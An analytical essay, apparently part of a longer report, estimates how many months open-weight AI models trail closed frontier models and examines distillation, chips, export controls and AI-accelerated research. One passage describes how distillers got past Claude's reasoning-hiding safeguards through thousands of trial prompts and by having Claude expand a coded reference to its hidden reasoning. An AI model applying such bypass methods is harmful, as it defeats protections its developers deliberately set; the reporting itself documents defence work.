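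The rule for near-ties matters more than that one-month difference. To estimate how uncertain the scores are, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index. An open-weight model counted as caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in as few as 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

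Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, shows why. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). However, the interval around its score ran from about 148 to 159, so under the lenient rule Kimi could count as matching considerably newer models.

The eight-point score gap also fits the stricter figure of six months better than Epoch's four. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, eight points represent nearly seven months of progress. Epoch's figure is generous because it is based on the most recent closed model that the best open-weight model might plausibly equal. Six months is more relevant for a buyer who wants the model that is more likely to be better.

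### Public and private tests

Epoch warns that even its estimates may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions secret. In a mid-2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

The analysts set thresholds on each test, usually at every five percentage points. They measured the lag as the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. The analysis used about 110 of these measurements.

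A threshold does not count toward the measured lag until an open-weight model crosses it. The analysts chose this rule to compare recent lags fairly with older ones, but it means that a large new lead for closed models may not show up for months.

Few benchmarks test every important model, so the analysts often had to judge whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold first. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make most of these decisions and overruled it in some cases, always to include more data. Nearly all the scores came from Epoch's collection of benchmark results, so the analysis is not fully independent of Epoch's index.

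On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) conclude nearly the opposite, that open-weight developers take about half as long to catch up in each new era of language models as in the one before. They define three eras and measure how long these developers took to match the closed model that opened each one. Matching o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models, took 8.5 months. In the current era of models that work as agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after six.

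Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which closed model is chosen to start each era. The method also measures only how long open-weight models take to match that first model, regardless of how far closed models have advanced by then. Both findings can therefore be true, because open-weight developers may be getting faster at copying each new kind of model while remaining just as far behind the newest one.

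### Why the lag is longer on private tests

The most common explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests. A developer can do this without cheating, by building practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark and using them for reinforcement learning. The model then improves at that kind of task without necessarily improving at much else. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that the leading Chinese developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than the American frontier labs do, because they want to appear close behind. He also considers their models strong, and thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this focus on benchmarks.

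CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is good evidence that the choice of tests matters. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. On CAISI's overall scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek solves half.

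CAISI's two software engineering tests seem at first to show a clear case of tuning. SWE-Bench Verified is a public test in which a model must fix real problems in well-known programs. PortBench is CAISI's private test, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
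| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench, which is public, and 34 behind on PortBench, which is private. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, shows almost exactly the same drop. OpenAI may have tuned its small model to the public test as well. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder for weaker models and so separates models that score similarly on SWE-Bench. Some of the wider gap on PortBench may therefore come from its difficulty rather than from its being private. Measuring how much would require public and private tests that are equally hard.

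Contamination, a separate problem from tuning, occurs when test questions or their answers get into the training data, so that a model can partly remember what it should work out. Keeping a test private protects against this only if its questions stay secret. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the private tests in the 17-benchmark analysis, and the companies that serve closed models have handled questions from ARC-AGI, another of them. These leaks would favour the closed models and make the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

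Poor hosting could have the same effect. Owners of private tests don't want their questions to reach a model's developer, so they often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise to keep no data. If a host sets up a model incorrectly, the model may perform slightly worse than it should, and the tester may never notice.

CAISI's results suggest that hosting is not the main cause. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips under its own control. After reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, it still found a lag of eight months. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI again hosted the weights itself and reproduced the developer's scores on two tests. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI judged its overall capability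 similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

### The forecast of zero lag on 3 December

In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) plotted the lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take that date very seriously and repeated the measurement for 18 separate benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had run. The average lag across those benchmarks was almost flat, at just under five months throughout the period.

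Coding accounted for much of the difference. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other tests had grown moderately. A combined index can therefore show steady convergence even when followers are catching up quickly in one area and falling slightly further behind in many others. Once the coding lag is close to zero, it can't fall much further, so it can no longer do much to lower the overall figure.

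In late October the forecast seemed to be coming true because, as 佘 reports, Artificial Analysis expected the release of K3.1 Pro's weights to cut the score gap on the Intelligence Index from twelve points to three. But on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Newer closed models probably explain most of the change, and the new version of the index may explain some of it.

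On 3 December, the lag on the Progress Index was 93 days, so the forecast of zero was wrong. Dborin's flat line of just under five months was closer, especially when compared with the average lag of about 130 days since late July. The comparison is rough because the Progress Index and the average of 18 benchmarks are different measures. Still, anyone who looked only at the score gap expected for 4 November would have thought open-weight models had nearly caught up, but four weeks later the gap was back to where it had been.

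### Lags in particular fields

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in public votes on front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after the launch, British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model was far behind at hacking.

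One of their tests used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest closed models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did this with none. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

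The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used such results to estimate the lag. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, it performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months, so the lag seems to have shortened.

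AISI considers the network result the weaker of the two because it rests on fewer tests. A model that stalls halfway through an attack may not know enough about hacking, or may be unable to follow a long plan. The simulated networks also lack active defenders. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, having made no special effort to get the most out of them.

The comparison also gives each model the same amount of text to work with rather than the same budget. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on a network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. More attempts won't help with a step the model can never complete, but where success depends partly on luck, the effective lag may be shorter than AISI's figures imply.

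Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a slightly longer, later estimate. The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of cyber capability. The two groups used different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag grew between July and October. It might grow, however, because in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen. Until an open-weight model matches them, those jumps will widen the gap in scores without immediately affecting the lag.

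Open-weight models have a similar lag in visual reasoning. Epoch AI tested whether models could understand 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture being assembled. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. The test is small and specialised, but it measures visual reasoning, which text benchmarks leave out.

There is less evidence on long documents. Lambert finds that open-weight models handle long contexts less reliably, so people using them as coding agents have to clear the context and start again more often. He bases this on his experience using the models and does not estimate how many months of lag it represents. Artificial Analysis includes a long-context test in version 4.3.2 of its Intelligence Index, but the overall score does not show whether a model is weak in that area.

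Professional work may matter most to paying customers, and researchers are still learning how to measure it. Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA test gives a model 220 tasks that require finished files. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares two models' work at a time, and the results become Elo ratings. The test captures more than a multiple-choice exam, but its ratings depend on the judges' taste.

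Lambert expects open-weight developers to struggle more in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare than they have in coding. A huge amount of code is on public websites, while good examples of professional work are mostly private. Cloutier and colleagues' experience fits this view, as they preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their own combination of agent tests. They attribute this to both Anthropic's software around the model and the limits of benchmarks, so their preference does not reflect the weights alone.

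### Models that outsiders cannot test

A public series measures the lag from the date a closed model becomes available, which may be long after the lab first had it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI. They estimate a gap of about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026.

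This could make some lags much longer. Amazon Ergo matched the level that Fable 5 reached publicly on 9 June. If Anthropic already had a model at that level in mid-February, Amazon published its weights about 289 days later, not 175. That is an upper limit on the lag between the two companies, because Amazon must also have had Ergo for some time before releasing it. The private lag between two developers equals the public lag, plus the time the closed developer held its model back, minus the time the open-weight developer did, but outsiders rarely know either delay.

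Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are not new, so they need not distort a trend. They do affect the size of the measured lag, and a change in how long labs delay release would affect the trend too. If frontier labs began to wait six months longer to release their best models, every public series would show open-weight developers catching up, even if those developers had made no extra progress.

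Some models never enter the series. Epoch's data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and give it no score on the index. Government testers are sometimes able to evaluate models withheld from general release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes one, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and its results suggest that the gap between withheld and generally available models is larger in some fields than in others. On the test of Chrome flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57%, against 41% for GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in the comparison, and 21% for GLM-5.2. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

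The public lag is the right measure for someone deciding which model to use next week, since they can't buy an unreleased model. The private lag matters more for what a lab can do with its own models, such as speeding up its research or finding security flaws before anyone else can.

### The estimates compared

| Measure | Date | Lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3.5 months | Wide interval, from 1.1 to 5.3 months |
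| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | Headline figure counts near-ties as catching up |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months | Covers a single open-weight model |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, public tests | Mid-2026 | 4–6 months | Developers can tune models to the tests |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, private tests | Mid-2026 | 8–10 months | Some tests only partly private; hosting may lower open-weight scores |
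| Dborin, average of 18 benchmarks | June 2026 | Just under 5 months | Hides opposite trends in coding and other fields |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months | Covers a single open-weight model |
| AISI, cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months | Few simulated networks, and no active defenders |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent tests | August 2026 | 4.8–6 months | Measures catch-up with the first models of an era, not the latest |
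| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Only 60 photographs from three builds |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Not comparable with AISI's earlier figures |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Catches the lag at its lowest point |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Depends on one index and one recent release |
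| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Covers only the best American open-weight model |

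## How followers close the gap

To stay only a few months behind the frontier labs, a developer has to keep reproducing their results, usually on a smaller budget. At the rates in Thompson's example, waiting four months cuts the cost of reaching a given level of capability by 11% through cheaper chips alone, and by 37% when better training methods are included. That saving is too small to explain how Moonshot or DeepSeek keeps up with much richer companies, so they must also be learning from the leaders faster than the average suggests.

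### Papers and people

Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which a frontier lab makes an advance, and other developers work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. The leader's plans are often visible early. Before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it had published research on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for his poker-playing AI. By mid-2024, every major lab was publishing research on having models reason for longer before answering.

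Competitors also learn from a release that an approach works, which saves them from testing many that don't. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview and described its training method in a paper, so the next follower had even less to work out.

People take methods with them when they change jobs. Several of the researchers behind Meta's first LLaMA model left for Mistral, a French start-up founded in 2023. By December of that year, Mistral had released Mixtral, one of the open-weight models that began to catch up with GPT-4. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that engineers in Silicon Valley also discuss their employers' technical secrets with friends after work. Chinese labs share ideas more deliberately and build on one another's published work, which Lambert considers an immense advantage. All of this is hard to measure, because nobody records what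 knowledge new employees bring from their previous jobs.

### Designs that need less computation

Most large open-weight models are now "mixtures of experts". The network contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per active weight per token, a token being a word or part of a word. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

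6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The same training would have taken 18 times as much computation if all 671 billion weights had been active. The true saving is smaller, because that model would also have been more capable.

Such designs may help rich developers more than poor ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example where a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. In that case, a small developer that reads about the method in a paper gets only a fraction of the benefit. The leading Chinese developers train at scales large enough to benefit, so this is more of a problem for universities and start-ups.

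### Learning from checkable tasks

A follower can use reinforcement learning to train a model on tasks that a computer can score, such as repairing a program until it passes a set of tests. This doesn't require a stronger model to supply the answers. Lambert expects open-weight models to stay close behind in coding for this reason and because so much code is public on GitHub.

The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose it makes 64 attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds and gives the model something to learn from. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success drops to 6%, and most of the computation is wasted. A follower can get past this stage by first imitating a model that already solves such tasks.

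### Distillation step by step

The usual procedure with a closed teacher has five steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as programming problems or conversations between its own model and its users.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies, including the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad replies by running the code, checking the answers or asking a model to judge them.
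4. It fine-tunes the student to reproduce the replies that are left.
5. It continues with reinforcement learning, often using the teacher to write tasks or grade the student's work.

In the fourth step, the student reads the prompt and the teacher's reply up to some point and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training penalty adds up how surprised it was by what the teacher actually wrote:

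penalty = −Σ log p(next token | prompt and reply so far)

If the student model gave the teacher's next token a 10% probability, the penalty is 2.3, and if it gave 90%, the penalty is 0.1. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty. A company distilling its own model can get more training information from each token because it can see the probabilities the teacher gave to all the alternatives, while an outsider usually sees only the text.

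Developers who distill a model want its reasoning as well as its answers, because a one-line answer to a hard problem contains very little to imitate. Several pages of working show which approaches the model tried and how it detected its mistakes.

In February 2026, Lambert argued that distillation probably explains much of how open-weight developers keep up, but that it matters less as developers use more reinforcement learning, because models then learn mostly from their own attempts. Evidence published since then suggests that developers use the two together, since several followers were using a closed model to build and run their reinforcement learning.

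### What Anthropic and the US government disclosed

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that are banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, so a follower can start learning from a new model almost as soon as it is public.

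The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
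| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | | No count given |

The totals cover different lengths of time, so they are a poor way to rank the campaigns. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, and Anthropic links it to three generations of Qwen models. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect the conversations of people who wanted to use Claude or OpenAI's models.

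Some of the traffic to Claude came from one company selling another's product. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and shown them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Moonshot also kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of passing off Claude's answers in the same way to some users of coding tools. This gives testers a good reason to run downloaded weights themselves, as CAISI does, so that they know which model is answering.

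The followers used Claude for much more than imitation. Zhipu had it judge outputs and write tasks with solutions, and Alibaba used it to build practice environments for reinforcement learning and to research model designs. In the earlier campaign, DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A follower can therefore copy a closed model's skills while giving its own model quite different defaults.

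Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, account details that matched the public profiles of senior staff, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. The public can't inspect the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter controls on the chips they need, so its account of what happened is stronger evidence than its view of how much the campaigns mattered.

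On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a broader joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026), covering extraction from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It names five of the seven companies Anthropic named, all but Xiaomi and SenseTime, and adds StepFun. OpenAI's models feature heavily. The agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 alone.

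The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Scale is evidence that the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't show how much the data improved their models. Some details in the advisory are also wrong or puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek extracted data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, among the sources. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use.

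One claim is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot unveiled K3 less than six weeks after Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 worldwide for part of that time. If the claim is right, the data must have gone into the last stages of post-training, because K3's pre-training would have been finished or nearly finished by then.

### The countermeasures of October 2026

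Anthropic had already made Claude summarise its reasoning before showing it to users, which makes a copied transcript less useful for training. Distillers found ways around this. One ran more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick, then used the successful tricks on a large scale. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a feature that gave users a coded reference to Claude's hidden reasoning. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

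On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99%. The Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), explains that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning. They can still train on ordinary answers. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and puts the false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

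The benefit to followers probably fell by less than the number of exchanges did. If Alibaba had lost 90% of its 151 million exchanges, it would still have had about 15 million, nearly as many as all three companies in the February disclosure combined. Anthropic's researchers found that distillation can improve a model significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The measured reduction also includes only extraction that Anthropic can detect.

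Distillers can also switch teachers. Zhipu first tried to extract Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards. It then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's top model, whose protections Zhipu's staff thought were weaker. One company's defences may therefore do little to prevent distillation unless its competitors have similar ones.

### How much of the lag distillation removes

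The number of exchanges used for distillation doesn't show how many months it saves followers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's disclosures nor the agencies' advisory quantifies distillation's role in China's AI sector.

A controlled experiment could measure how much time distillation saves. A developer would post-train two copies of the same base model on equal total budgets. The first copy would be trained on a stronger model's outputs. For the second, the developer would use none of those outputs and spend the money saved on human-written examples and more reinforcement learning. It would then run private tests on both copies. If the first scored three points higher on Epoch AI's index, where the frontier rises by 14 points a year, distillation would have saved about two and a half months.

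The second team needs its budget for the result to be fair, because a company that lost access to Claude would try other ways to improve its model. Comparing a distilled model with one that skipped distillation would exaggerate the effect. The experiment would also have to be large, since a method that helps a small student a lot may do little for a model already close to its teacher.

Anthropic's countermeasures offer an easier way to test how much distillation matters. If it matters as much as the US agencies believe, companies that relied heavily on Claude's reasoning should fall further behind in 2027 than followers that did not, mostly in the skills they had targeted, such as coding and tool use. It is too early to look for this effect. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights just over three weeks after the announcement, and it would have collected most of its training data before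 then. Stockpiled transcripts could also hide the effect for some time.

### Computing power and export controls

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have vastly more resources than the open-weight developers, and Lambert is surprised that their lead is so small. The lead may be small because performance rises only with the logarithm of computation, so ten times as many chips produce a fairly modest improvement.

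Public data on who has how much computing power is incomplete. When Epoch AI counted known AI supercomputers in May 2025, about three-quarters of their computing power was in the United States and 15% was in China. The count covered only a minority of the world's capacity and is now old. It also sorted machines by location, and Chinese companies have rented chips in other countries. The five-to-one ratio between the United States and China is still a useful rough guide, but the ratio between any two developers could be quite different.

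The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules several times. The controls did not prevent DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3. It is harder to say whether they delayed these models, because nobody can observe what the same companies would have built with unlimited chips. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching K3, which suggests that a shortage of computing power limits how many people a follower can serve, even after it has trained a strong model. Such a shortage also gives the company a reason to publish weights and let others host the model.

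Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. It says the fast progress of Chinese labs depends in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models, so it doesn't prove that the controls failed, and that extracting those capabilities at scale requires advanced chips. The last claim is only partly convincing. When a follower queries Claude, the replies are computed on the American side, and fine-tuning a model on them can be very cheap, as DeepSeek's reported $10,000 runs show. Chips matter much more for training the base model and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

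Chips alone are also not enough to close the gap. Amazon has no trouble getting them, but its model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In June 2026 the US government tried controlling access to the models themselves. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. While it lasts, a shutdown like this stops all distillation of the models, but also all legitimate use.

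### Cheap training and secret methods

Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had done more than anything else to improve models' capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had usually been too high. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that many of the models used far less. backslashN cites a clarification that the 10²⁶ figure includes post-training.

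A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour each. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a typical training run, so the job would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. Dozens of companies and many governments could afford that. DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth as much computation.

This is encouraging for followers, provided they know how to use the computation. Suppose a leader reaches a level of capability with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of $70 million. A follower whose methods are four times less efficient would need $280 million. At a 61-fold disadvantage, the largest that Mertens and colleagues found between developers, it would need over $4 billion. If somebody leaks or publishes the missing methods, the same follower would need only $70 million. The less computation leaders use,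 the more their position depends on secrets such as those Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, and secrets are easier to copy than data centres.

The price of a final training run also excludes the cost of the experiments that led to it. Researchers test far more ideas than they use, and many tests need large training runs of their own. Kaplan therefore says that algorithms have dominated but still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A follower can skip most of the failed experiments by copying a finished method, but it has to pay for its own if it wants to overtake the leader.

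Training with less compute also creates a problem for governments. backslashN points to a proposed international agreement that would let developers safely publish their algorithms, because inspectors would monitor every data centre big enough to use them. If frontier models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, inspectors would have to watch many more data centres, and some may already be too small to notice.

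### AI that speeds up AI research

Frontier labs could pull away if their best models make their own researchers much faster. Cotra (2026) makes this case in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic's capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, measured by its internal version of Epoch AI's index. METR concluded that AI automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

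Cotra then estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Progress comes from more computation and from better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate and overall progress doubles, algorithms have to make up the whole difference, so they must improve more than twice as fast. With c for the old growth rate of computation and m for that of algorithms, the required speed-up is:

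(2(c + m) − c)/m = 2 + c/m

Algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast if computation used to contribute half as much as they did, or 3 times as fast if it contributed the same amount. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

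If research at this pace produces better models, and those models speed up research again, a lead of a few months could become very large. The labs would use those models internally before releasing them, so followers could not yet distil them.

The first doubt about this case is how much labour has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a discussion of that figure started by METR's Thomas Kwa, one commenter points out that if researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and every project needed both in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could only double their output. Under those assumptions, an eightfold rise in code must include code that people would not have bothered to write before, much of which may be worth less.

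According to *My picture of the present in AI*, engineers work 1.6 times as fast with AI, but overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast because engineering is just one part of research. Cotra's reasoning gives almost the same result when applied to the 1.6 figure. The square root of 1.6 is about 1.26, and if algorithms account for 60 to 80% of progress, the overall speed-up is 1.16 to 1.21. The disagreement is about whether AI makes researchers 1.6 times as productive or ten times.

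Limited computing power could also slow research. If the best methods only work in large training runs, even a thousand automated researchers will have to wait for chips. Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small, since companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

Followers can automate their research too. Alibaba used Claude to develop its training systems, and MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent for its own software. As long as the labs sell access to strong models, or somebody publishes weights that are nearly as good, the leader's advantage from automation comes only from having better internal models than everyone else can use and more chips to run them on.

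The public record so far suggests that followers have kept up with the leaders. If a follower had been four months behind in October 2025 and kept its old pace while the leader's doubled, it would have been eight months behind a year later, with a score gap four times as large. Moonshot's lag has instead averaged about 130 days, or just over four months, since late July. Either followers sped up too, or Anthropic's pace doubled partly because it was catching up with its American rivals. The second explanation would fit the steady rise of the frontier on Epoch AI's public index.

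But a lead from automated research would appear first inside the labs. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. It says the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Followers can't rent or distil the November model until Anthropic releases it.

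## Decisions to publish or restrict weights

Open-weight models stay within months of the frontier because a handful of companies keep releasing the weights of models that are expensive to train, and any of these companies could stop. If the Chinese developers stopped, products built on their models would fall behind, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. At the frontier's current pace, a company still using Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2027 would be about 14 points further behind the best closed model on Epoch AI's index than it is now.

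### What a developer gains by publishing

Publishing weights costs the most for companies that make their money by selling access to their models. Once the weights are out, any host can offer the same model without earning back the cost of training it. Suppose a model would bring its developer $200 million in profit before a successor replaces it, and publishing would shift 60% of that to other hosts. The developer would lose $120 million, so publishing makes business sense only if it brings in more than that elsewhere.

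Nvidia makes its money on chips. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) explains that Nvidia gains whenever open models lead more companies to build on its hardware, even if the models earn nothing. Amazon earns money when customers run Ergo on its Bedrock service. Thinking Machines, an American start-up that published the model Inkling, sells a service for fine-tuning open-weight models.

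A developer that trails the leaders also has less to lose by publishing its weights. Few customers will pay full price for the fifth-best closed model, but many will try a free one, build tools around it and download its successor. The free model also limits what the leaders can charge for tasks it does nearly as well as their models.

Governments also have reasons to encourage publication. According to the Jamestown Foundation, open weights help Beijing offset a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. They also let government, financial and military users run AI offline, without depending on a foreign provider that could cut them off. This last benefit doesn't require publication, since a Chinese developer could give its weights only to the army.

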